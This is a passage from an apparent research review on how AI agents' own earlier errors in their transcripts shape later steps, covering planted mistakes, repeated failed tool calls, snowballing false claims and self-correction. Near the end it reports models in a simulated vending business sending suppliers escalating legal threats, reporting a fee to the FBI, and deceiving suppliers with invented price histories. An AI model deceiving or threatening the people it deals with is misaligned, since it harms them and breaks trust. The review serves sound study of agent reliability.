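Nam and colleagues also tested the commercial models GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last with a small allowance for thinking. Planting five wrong solutions under the model's name cut accuracy on programming problems by 36% on average, and planting wrong answers in the same way cut it by 37% on questions about shapes. Wrong suggestions from the user cut accuracy slightly more, by 45% and 39%, so attributing the errors to the model didn't make them more harmful.

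Unlike in the running sum, the user asks the same question each time in this test, so a model can go wrong simply by repeating the planted answer. Nam and colleagues checked for this in seven small models, using science questions with four options. After ten planted errors, between 75% and 99% of the models' wrong answers matched the planted one. If the models had chosen evenly among the three wrong options, a third would have matched. Repeating an old answer can't explain the running-sum result, because each turn needs a new number. The loss of accuracy in Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that some thinking isn't enough protection when an earlier wrong answer addresses the same question the model has to answer.

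*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents evidence against the pessimism about compounding errors and self-conditioning. A model computed MD5, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on the ones before. One uncorrected mistake ruins the fingerprint, so a model needs about 99.65% accuracy per step for a 50% chance of finishing correctly. The result is fair evidence on compounding, but a run without mistakes can't test how the model would respond to its own errors. Greater accuracy means self-conditioning happens less often, but doesn't necessarily reduce its effect when a mistake does occur.

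### Do errors cluster in real tasks because the tasks are hard?

In an appendix, Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings. They used a published collection of failed agent runs in which other researchers had noted the reason for each failure, and picked out cases where the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes or misjudged its progress because of what it had written before. They estimated that about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, looked like self-conditioning, compared with 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% in GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants.

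These figures don't separate self-conditioning from task difficulty. An agent that can't find a product on a confusing site will make one bad search after another, and would do so even if someone erased the first from its transcript. Nobody edited the transcripts to test whether removing early mistakes reduced later ones. The collection also contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents made the same early mistakes and recovered. Sinha and colleagues say that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in these tasks, which is one reason they prefer a controlled experiment.

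Comparing several runs of the same task is a better test, because the difficulty is the same and the runs differ by chance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of this kind on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. For the same model and task, a tool call that departed from the standard solution made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. If only the immediately preceding call matters, this makes departures about 29% more common overall than they would be if the preceding call were always standard (1 / (1 − 0.227) ≈ 1.29).

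That comparison rules out differences between tasks as an explanation, but a wrong call also changes the agent's situation. If an agent opens the wrong folder, the next call in the standard solution may no longer make sense, and it may be right to depart from that solution again. The analysis therefore measures the combined effect of the text and the changed environment.

Many other findings don't control for difficulty at all. Wang and colleagues note that a GPT-4 programming agent eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% after a failed edit. The drop could occur because some files are harder to edit. They also cite evidence that methods for predicting failure early in a run mostly distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, and do little better than chance at predicting which runs of the same task will fail. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that an error at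 one step of a long chain of reasoning makes an error at the next more likely. But in its model, the error rate also rises as the chain gets longer, even when every step so far is correct, so errors would be more frequent later in a chain even if they didn't cause each other.

A long run can also fail because of a single uncorrected error. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, defines a cascade error as a turn that is correct in itself but fails because it uses a wrong result from an earlier turn. For example, if an agent removes the wrong rows from a table at turn 3, all its later averages will be wrong, even though it is no worse at computing averages. Errors specific to long tasks made up at least 52% of failures in every model tested, and cascades were the largest category of these errors.

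The failures that Wang and colleagues examined fit this description. They had Claude trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest error that caused the failure. That error typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These agents mostly failed to notice a mistake they had already made, which is harmful even if it doesn't make new mistakes more likely.

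### Counting records

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tried to separate these effects by scoring several parts of each answer individually. The model, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records, each with a short code and two numbers. For each record, it had to write a running count of records processed, copy the code in capitals and add the two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Its own answers stayed in the transcript, right or wrong. Serval ran 20 ledgers on each of two machines.

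The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. Errors in the sums and copied codes stayed at 0.4% to 0.5% of steps on the first machine, although the data don't rule out a moderate rise. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. The chance of a first error in recognizing duplicates was 0.19% per step before step 200 and about 1.1% afterwards.

Self-conditioning would also produce this pattern, but most of it arose because the task got harder as the model had more codes to remember. The model didn't get worse at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. It often missed repeats from 150 steps back, which can only occur late in a ledger. It also mistook new codes for old ones more often, once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it.

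Serval then counted only steps before which the model had made no errors of any kind. The error rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one machine and by a similar amount on the other. Those counts are small, but self-conditioning can't have caused this rise, because the model had no earlier errors to condition on. Falling accuracy over a run is therefore weak evidence for self-conditioning unless the experiment also controls what the model reads, as the running-sum experiment did.

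Serval's next experiment confirms that the model relied on its own text. Around step 100, he added 10 to the counter in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs, he stated the correct count before every later record, and the model returned to the correct count within two steps. The lasting error is a cascade, since the model kept adding one correctly to a wrong number. The scoring in the running-sum experiment would have marked all those later steps as correct.

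Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, which made the model lose count in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. Stating the right count before every record prevented all of these errors, while neutral text of the same length prevented none. Stating it only once, straight after the first error, was less reliable. The model returned to the right count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but later lost it again in 4 of those. In 5 runs it kept counting from its own wrong number.

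The runs with irrelevant text also test whether errors spread from one part of the task to another. Over full ledgers of 400 records, 5,072 of 8,000 answers on one machine had a wrong counter. If errors make a model continue as a careless author would, errors in its sums should have become more common too. But errors in sums and codes occurred in 0.58% of steps, compared with 0.77% without the irrelevant text. On the other machine the two rates were about equal, though the uncertainty allows for an increase of up to about 60%. The test isn't decisive, because a counter that is always too high by the same amount looks consistent from line to line and may not read as careless. Still, it suggests that the harm from an error can stay within the steps that use it.

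These results come from one family of models, run without thinking. A counter that only goes up by one is far simpler than a running sum, which probably explains why the counter held up without interference while the running totals failed within 15 turns.

### Errors in an agent's own code

The experiments so far concern the direct path, through the transcript. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies the indirect path, through an agent's own code. It uses 36 programming problems, each divided into several stages. In one problem, the agent must build a tool that searches Python files, then add support for other languages, then add searches based on the structure of the code. At each stage, the agent receives the new requirements and the code it has written so far, but none of the earlier conversation.

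The team measured what they call erosion, the concentration of a program's complexity in a few overgrown functions. They weight each function by the number of independent paths through it, multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with more than ten paths. Erosion increased during 77% of runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code increased in 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 in eight stages as the agent added near-identical branches for seven settings instead of writing one shared routine.

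None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 public projects. It rose in 53% of the public projects' histories. The comparison with people is approximate because the public projects had different purposes and their developers weren't working through the same requirements.

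We can't conclude from this design that bad code led to worse code. Later stages ask for more features, and programs with more features tend to be more complex no matter who wrote the earlier parts. Each stage also repeats the tests from previous stages, so one old bug can cause a failure at every later stage. To isolate the effect of the agent's own code, the team would have to replace it with a clean version at some stage and compare how the agent does from there with how it does when it continues from its own code. Orlanski and colleagues chose not to do this because they wanted agents to deal with the consequences of their own decisions.

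Two of their results cast some doubt on the idea that messy code makes the next stage fail. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next stage (−0.018), while program length had a weak negative correlation (−0.212). A prompt listing bad habits to avoid also cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. If code deteriorated in proportion to how messy it already was, the cleaner programs should have deteriorated more slowly, but in most cases they got worse at about the same pace. The agents may keep adding code in the same way regardless of what is already in the files.

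*Beyond Isolated Tasks* comes closer to the missing comparison. It tests agents on 963 successive changes to six Python projects and finds that isolated tests overstate agents' ability by up to 20 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to the lasting effects of past mistakes. In an isolated test, the agent starts from the project developers' code, so the gap does reflect the difference between human code and the agent's own. But that difference includes everything about the agent's earlier work that makes the next change harder, not just mistakes.

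In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) edited the transcript and the environment separately. They used tasks in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. They saved 319 runs at a point where the agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. With the original transcript, the models got 50% of the next entries right. When the team rewrote the transcript to show the agent entering the right value, but left the wrong one in the grid, accuracy fell to 44%.

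Removing errors from the history improved accuracy in the running-sum experiment, where the errors existed only in the transcript. In the grid experiment, rewriting the transcript left the wrong value in the grid and removed the record of the action that had put it there. Keeping the error in the transcript and adding a note that identified it and gave the right value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note of the same length. Some of the gain comes from giving the models the right value, but the rewritten transcript contained that value too. Rewriting lowered accuracy even on entries it didn't concern, which Pakhomov and colleagues can't explain.

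## Does seeing an action fail stop an agent from repeating it?

When a tool call fails, the agent gets an error message, which is a weaker version of the corrective note from the grid experiment. The message is evidence against repeating the call, but the failed call is also in the transcript, and induction heads can copy it.

### Measuring the effect of a recorded failure

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured which of the two had more influence on six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models worked in a simulated office with twelve tools, including a calendar and a contact list. Suppose a user asks what is on the calendar for 19 September 2026, and the calendar tool accepts only dates written as 2026-09-19. Gumaan inserted a failed call with the date written as "September 19, 2026", followed by the tool's error message. He then compared the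 model's probability of writing exactly that call before and after the insertion:

corrective gain = log P(failed call | transcript before the attempt) − log P(failed call | transcript with the attempt and its error)

A positive gain means that the recorded failure made the call less likely, as harness designers intend. The gain was negative for all six models, and in at least 90% of cases for each model. It averaged −17.4 in natural log units for a whole call, or about −1 per token, so each token of the failed call became nearly three times as likely on average.

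Gumaan also compared four candidate calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of their total probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. If the models had always written their most likely next token, they would have reproduced the failed call exactly in an average of 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. The rate was 27% to 43% for the three SmolLM2 models, 3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. In the last two, the failed call became much more likely but was never the top choice.

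### Copying or misreading

The models might repeat a call because its text is in the transcript, or because they misunderstand the error message. To separate these causes, Gumaan made another version of each transcript in which a neutral reply followed the failed call, acknowledging it without indicating whether it had worked. This splits the change into two terms:

copying term = log P(failed call | attempt and neutral reply) − log P(failed call | before the attempt)

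meaning term = log P(failed call | attempt and error) − log P(failed call | attempt and neutral reply)

The copying term and the meaning term add up to the corrective gain with its sign reversed. The copying term averaged 14.5 out of 17.4, or 83% of the effect. The meaning term was slightly positive, perhaps because an error message often names the tool and the argument again. It would have been clearly negative if the models had learned from the error messages.

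In a second test, three of the models had to repair short Python programs. The interpreter's error messages did make these models slightly less likely to repeat a failed program, but the copying term was typically about 60 times as large as this effect.

Further variations also suggest that the model repeats the call largely because its text is in the transcript. When Gumaan recorded a different wrong call as the failed one, the log-probability of the original call was 13.7 lower than with the usual record, so most of the effect depends on that exact call being present. Shortening the error message made no clear difference, and neither did expanding it to name the argument the model should have used. An error message that quoted the failed call made repetition a little more likely (by 0.7), and a second failure of the same call made it much more likely (by 3.3).

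Adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability by only 0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The instruction leaves the call in the transcript, where the model can still copy it. Gumaan removed 76% of the effect by replacing the call with a short description, for example that an attempt to use the calendar had failed because an argument was badly formatted. In the models tested with both, just stating that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call rather than from explaining the failure. On tool calls, the failed call was still somewhat more likely than before any attempt, even with the description.

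These models are more than a hundred times smaller than Qwen3-235B, and the effect weakened as model size increased. Within the SmolLM2 family, the gain was −23.9 in the smallest model and −13.9 in the largest, mainly because the larger models copied less. A line through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan warns against treating the line as a prediction.

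### When the agent makes its own mistakes

Gumaan planted the failed calls in that experiment, but also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks for up to six steps each, always choosing the most likely next token. Gumaan varied the harness to change what the model read after a failure and whether it could write the same call again.

| After a failure | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
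|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Keep both and add "do not repeat" | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Delete the attempt (clean restart) | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Replace the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keep both but block exact repeats | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Use a description and block exact repeats | 7% | 4% | 33% |

The clean restart did worst because it restored the transcript that had led to the mistake. A model that always picks the most likely token writes the same call every time it reads the same text. The 80% is close to the maximum, since the first failure in a run can't be a repeat.

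Keeping the failure in the transcript, rather than deleting it, cut exact repetition from 80% to 31%, which complicates the finding that feedback backfires. The planted calls were mostly ones the model was unlikely to make, so seeing them could easily make them more likely. The agent's own failed calls were already its first choice, so any change to the transcript could have led it to choose something else. Gumaan did not use neutral replies in these runs, so we can't tell whether the error message itself reduced repetition or whether any added text would have.

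With only 24 tasks, several of the differences are uncertain. The "do not repeat" instruction could have had no effect on repetition or could have greatly reduced it. The instruction did raise the number of tasks solved, though Gumaan doesn't claim to know why. The description's effect on repetition falls just short of statistical significance.

Less repetition also didn't mean more success. In one task, which was to save a converted distance to a file, the agent wrote the same faulty call five times. When the harness blocked exact repeats, the agent added fragments of the error message to the faulty call as an extra argument. Across the runs, 18% of the model's actions were sentences, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting, instead of tool calls. Changing how the harness records failures doesn't stop the model from writing these.

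### Should an agent retry from a clean transcript?

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends the clean restart that did so badly in Gumaan's test. The recommendation comes from a mathematical model of an agent that attempts a task of T steps and must get every step right. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability ε₀. If the attempt fails, it stays in the transcript and raises the failure rate to ε₁ on every later attempt. The chances of success are then p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T on the first attempt and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T on each retry, which gives

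P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

Yang fitted this model to two published figures for Verdent, a programming agent, on a set of 500 real software problems. Verdent solved 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If retries were independent and as good as first attempts, it should have solved 98.6% within three, 17.4 percentage points more than it did. The model matches the real figure only if p₁, the success rate of each retry, is as low as 11.3%. Assuming eight steps per attempt, the failure rate per step rises from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on retries, a "cascade ratio" of 7.1. The choice of eight steps matters little, since with twenty the ratio would be about 7.6.

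The fit is weak evidence that the old attempt caused the later failures. Yang set the one unknown, p₁, from the only remaining figure, so the formula was bound to match. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes up to three consecutive attempts at each problem, but doesn't state that the failed attempt stayed in the transcript. Differences in difficulty between problems could produce the same numbers. Suppose 18.8% of the problems were beyond the agent, and each attempt at the others started with a clean transcript and had a 94% chance of success. The agent would then solve 76% of all the problems on the first attempt and 81% within three.

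Yang reports two other agents whose retries did start afresh. Assuming that their attempts were independent overestimated their success within five attempts by 37.2 and 34.9 points, which Yang attributes to some tasks being harder than others. Gaps larger than Verdent's can therefore arise without any failed attempt in the transcript.

Clearing the transcript helps if the agent is more likely to repeat a mistake with the failed attempt in view than to make it from a clean transcript. Yang assumes that failed attempts raise the error rate, and the conclusion that clearing always helps follows from that assumption. Gumaan's planted calls fit that assumption, since their share of the probability was 0.54 with the failure in view and 0.06 without it. In the free runs, the model repeated its own mistake every time from the same clean transcript, so clearing could not help and might hurt.

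Most agents sample their outputs with some randomness, which Gumaan acknowledges would supply the variation that his clean restarts lacked. If an agent's error was a chance slip, with q at 0.1, a retry from a clean transcript will probably succeed. But if the agent misreads a tool's date format nine times in ten, there is a 73% chance that three clean retries will all fail. That agent needs information about what went wrong, and a description of the failure provides it without including the failed call, which the agent might copy.

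In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 larger reasoning models mathematics, science, coding and puzzle problems, either alone or with one or two wrong solutions that the model had to check before writing its own. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy was 51% without a wrong solution and 18% with one. GPT-5's average fell from 86% to 83%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 96% to 94%.

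Telling the models that the solution was wrong and warning them not to copy its answer did not prevent large drops in accuracy on most tasks. This resembles the failure of the "do not repeat" instruction, but here the wrong solution affected more than the models' final answers. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were structurally closer to the wrong solution than those they wrote without seeing it. GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy even among responses that correctly rejected the wrong solution, though two other models recovered.

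The wrong solutions came from the three open models that did best on each task, so most of the models were shown another model's mistakes. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a model having made the error itself. Cheng and colleagues also selected problems that those three models solved only some of the time, where a fresh attempt has the best chance of succeeding. The small losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that, for these two models, a useful error message could easily outweigh the harm of keeping a failed attempt.

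### Repeated calls in larger models

Large models also repeat tool calls, but at very different rates. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions by searching databases or Wikipedia, and counted the tasks in which an agent repeated a call with the same arguments. On the Wikipedia questions, Gemini-3-Flash did so in 45.5% of tasks and GPT-5-mini in 39.5%, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B each did so in less than 1%. When the search tool considered only the top result, and so failed more often, Gemini-3-Flash's rate rose to 66.9%.

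The two models that repeated themselves most are both reasoning models, so the ability to think before acting doesn't prevent loops. In one run, Gemini-3-Flash searched for the occupations of the director John Schlesinger, received an error, and then made the identical search. Its reasoning before each search reads as though it were just starting on the question, so it may have worked out the same search again instead of copying it. The study doesn't show which happened, because nobody edited the failed calls and the count also includes repeats of calls that had worked.

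The rates on the Wikipedia questions fell to 5.9% for Gemini-3-Flash and 6.3% for GPT-5-mini when the agents planned all their calls in advance and revised the plan only after a failure. Otani and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to change its approach, rather than try the same thing again, when it writes out the whole remaining plan instead of choosing only the next call.

*SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of scientific tool use, also found that models often fail to act on errors. The median model responded to only 32.9% of error signals, and changes of strategy succeeded in 15.3% of cases. The best models also made mistakes but got out of the resulting loops, while weaker models stayed stuck.

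### How often agents recover unaided

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied what happened after agents made errors in 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. In one example, an agent looking for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake a step later, and eventually reopened the airline's site. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without help. They recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. Recovery usually took two or three steps, but in one case it took 78.

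The rate also depended on the model. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. On tasks where all three made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about 21 points.

These figures don't measure how often an agent repeats a failed action, because Duan and colleagues count one error and one recovery even if the agent clicks the wrong button ten times before finding the right one. The figures do show that an agent often recovers from a mistake in its transcript, even after repeating it.

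Duan and colleagues also looked at what happened when an agent recovered from one error and later made another in the same run. The agent recovered from the later error in 76.0% of cases if the two errors were of the same type, and in 47.5% if they were of different types. They suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. That is plausible, but some types of error are easier to fix, and the same-type comparison favours those types because the agent had already recovered from the first error. A run with many easy errors also counts many times, since every recovered error is paired with each later one. In the same-type cases, the agent may have learned how to fix that type of error, but it had not learned to avoid it.

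Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. A run can show partial recovery only if it contains at least two errors, so that group probably includes harder tasks, and its low completion rate doesn't show that partial recovery brings no benefit. The high completion rate after full recovery doesn't prove that recovery caused success either, since easier tasks would make both more likely.

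### Loops in a simulated business

Early tests of long-running agents produced some striking loops. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. Typically, the agent assumed a delivery had arrived, tried to restock the machine and got an error. Waiting would have solved the problem, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily threats of legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

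In another run, o3-mini started writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness couldn't execute. It continued for about 1,300 messages, despite repeated reminders from the harness to use its tools. The model could read only the most recent 30,000 tokens, so its own repeated messages probably filled much of its transcript. That would strengthen any tendency to copy, but Backlund and Petersson did not edit the transcripts to test this. They checked whether agents stopped making sales around when their transcripts reached the limit, and found little correlation (0.17 across nine models).

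Later models do far better. *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to its original test, runs for a simulated year and scores the final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra turned its $500 into $15,515 on average, with a margin of $1,074, too small for any of its runs to have collapsed as the early ones did. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages between $9,235 and $14,428 for those three models. The main problem it reports is that all three deceived their suppliers, for example by inventing price histories.

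## Do models defend claims because they made them earlier?

Unlike a failed tool call, a false claim usually produces no error message, so it stays in the transcript and later steps can rely on it. After its false note about the refundable Tuesday fare, the booking agent may tell the user they can cancel at any time. If the user points to the fine print, the agent may insist on its own reading. If the harness prompts it to review the booking before paying, it may approve a purchase it would have questioned in someone else's transcript.

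An agent could do any of these things without defending itself, though each looks like self-defence. The promise about cancelling follows from the note no matter who wrote it, so an agent can build on a false claim without being attached to it. An agent that insists on its reading or approves its own booking may be attached to what it said, or it may treat its earlier judgement as evidence that the fare is refundable.

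### Building on a false claim

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, used the term "snowballing" for making further false claims that support or build on an earlier one. In one example, they asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 said it wasn't and gave the factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. When they asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

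The team wrote 500 questions of this kind on each of three topics: prime numbers, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of one-way flights connects two cities. A model does a limited amount of computation before each token, too little to settle questions about primes or flight routes in one step. Yet ChatGPT and GPT-4 began more than 95% of their replies with "yes" or "no". ChatGPT was right 39.9% of the time and GPT-4 16.6%. Whenever they were wrong, they went on to justify the answer. When the team presented the false claims from those justifications in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

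Every claim in the new sessions was false, so a model with a habit of answering "no" would also have done well. Such a habit can't be the whole explanation, because on the senator and flight questions the models' original mistake was to answer "yes". The result is good evidence that the models could recognise many of these claims as false and made them anyway because of how their reply had begun. Self-delusion, as Ortega and colleagues describe it, would produce the same pattern. A person who says that a number isn't prime usually has a factor in mind, but GPT-4's "no" was little better than a guess.

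The experiment doesn't show that it matters who gave the wrong answer. If a user had told GPT-4 that 9677 isn't prime and asked for its factors, the model might have invented the same ones. Nam and colleagues found that wrong suggestions from the user did slightly more damage than wrong answers attributed to the model.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all errors on the senator questions and cut them to at most 10% on the prime-number questions and 30% on the flight questions. The remaining mistakes still snowballed, and in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, the reasoning contained a claim that the model would reject when asked about it separately.

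### Snowballing in longer answers

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same effect in long factual answers. Four Qwen3 models, with thinking turned off, wrote about several hundred topics, and Claude checked each factual claim against the web. The measure is a relative risk:

relative risk = P(next claim unsupported | this claim unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this claim supported)

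The relative risk was 1.28 for the smallest model and 2.85 for the largest, where a value of 1 would mean that a false claim does not change the chance that the next one is false. But a model that lacks information about a topic will get nearly everything about it wrong, and this alone would make false claims follow one another. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the calculation on mixed responses, which contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim.

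| Qwen3 model | Relative risk, all responses | Relative risk, mixed responses | Unsupported after a supported claim (mixed) | Unsupported after an unsupported claim (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 1.28 | 1.08 | 74% | 80% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.93 | 1.40 | 48% | 68% |
| 4 billion | 2.25 | 1.54 | 39% | 60% |
| 8 billion | 2.85 | 1.71 | 29% | 50% |

This control removes topics on which the model got everything wrong or everything right, but not the differences among the remaining topics. Suppose each claim has a 15% chance of being false in half of the mixed responses and a 59% chance in the other half, and no claim influences any other. A claim would then be false about 50% of the time after a false one and 29% of the time after a true one, matching the figures for the largest model. The relative risk of 1.71 could therefore arise without any snowballing. Knowledge also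 varies within a topic. A model may know about a politician's career but not her childhood, and would then make several false claims in a row about her childhood.

The control can also remove real snowballing. If a response opens with a false claim and everything after it builds on that claim, the response contains nothing true, so the control discards it. The actual effect could be smaller or larger than the table suggests.

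Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models snowball faster also depends on measuring the effect as a ratio. In mixed responses, a preceding false claim raised the chance of another by 20 percentage points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 21 points in the 8-billion-parameter model. The ratio grew because the larger model made fewer false claims after true ones. The percentage-point increase was about the same in every model except the smallest, where it was only 6 points.

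Chakrabarti also intervened while models were writing, using a larger model from the same family as a reference. Where the two models' predictions diverged sharply, the method lowered the probability of the words on which their disagreement was most unusual. Doing this only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would otherwise have come next, so the topic had not made those errors inevitable. But the larger model supplies information about which words are wrong, which could also prevent errors after a true claim. A more direct test would replace the false claim with a true one and let the model continue.

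Follow-up errors may also be harder to detect. A common warning sign of an error is high semantic entropy, which means that the model's answers vary widely in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. In these models, semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first one in the series. This suggests that the models were more certain of the follow-up errors than of the first.

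### Refusing to revise an answer

An experimenter can test whether a model holds on to an answer by comparing what it does when it can see that answer with what it does when it can't. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave the model made-up advice, attributed to another language model with a supposed accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The team left the first answer visible in the transcript in half of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

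Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer in 85.0% of trials with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Psychologists call this a choice-supportive bias, a tendency to think better of an option after choosing it. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, also changed its answer less often when the first answer was visible (18.1%) than when it was hidden (42.6%).

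Gemma reread the question instead of just copying the visible answer. The team asked it which of two numbers is even, a question it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials and its own correct answer in only 8.8%. The team also tested whether models rely more on text in the transcript than on facts they have to recall, by inventing cities and listing their latitudes in the prompt. The bias was about as large as before.

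Yet these models were also easily swayed. Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in confidence with the change Bayes' rule prescribes, given the model's initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. When Gemma couldn't see its own answer, its confidence moved 2.6 times as far as it should have after the adviser disagreed, but only 1.1 times as far after the adviser agreed. GPT-4o abandoned 83.8% of its answers after disagreement even when it could see them, and 87.9% when it couldn't. So models may hold on to a claim most firmly when nobody contradicts it, as with the note about the fare, which stays in the transcript for sixteen steps without anyone commenting on it.

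### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models respond to the same error in two places. In one version, the error is in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains the error and the model starts a new reply. The errors range from trivial (1 + 1 = 3) to mistakes in the middle of long mathematical solutions. The measure is

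blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without thinking, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

These models could correct many of the errors, since they did so when the user made them. But continuing a reply differs from answering a message in more than who wrote the error. After the words "The answer is 3", the most natural continuation is to stop, whereas a user's message calls for a response. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate these factors and claims only that conversational role matters, leaving open whether authorship does.

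Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases without it and 79.3% with it, compared with 89.4% in thinking mode. It would be surprising for one word to help this much if the models were defending the error. It seems more likely that they had not started to check for one. However, all the answers in the benchmark are wrong, so these results don't show whether "Wait" also makes models change correct answers.

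Tsui traces the problem to the examples used in training. People rarely publish answers in which they make a mistake and then correct it. In five ordinary collections of training conversations, the typical reply contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical reply contained 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples from one of those collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that thinking protected Qwen3 from planted errors.

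Evidence also comes from inside two small models, where Tsui found a pattern of activity that differed depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's reply. Shifting the activity towards the user pattern made the models correct more of their own errors, even though the text stayed the same. Adding "Wait" barely changed this pattern, so it must work in some other way.

These errors were all planted, and the test is harder to apply to a model's real errors. To collect real errors, the experimenter looks for replies in which the model made a mistake and didn't fix it. This selection guarantees that the model's accuracy with the error in its own reply is 0%, so the formula no longer measures anything. The experimenter can still measure the share of these errors that the model corrects when they come from the user, which was only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this share as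 a lower bound on the errors that the model knew enough to catch. That is open to doubt, because when only failures are selected, almost any change to the prompt might lead the model to correct a few borderline cases. Most of the other errors may have been beyond the model's knowledge. The 64.5% therefore doesn't measure how often an agent fails to correct itself in ordinary use.

### Judging one's own work

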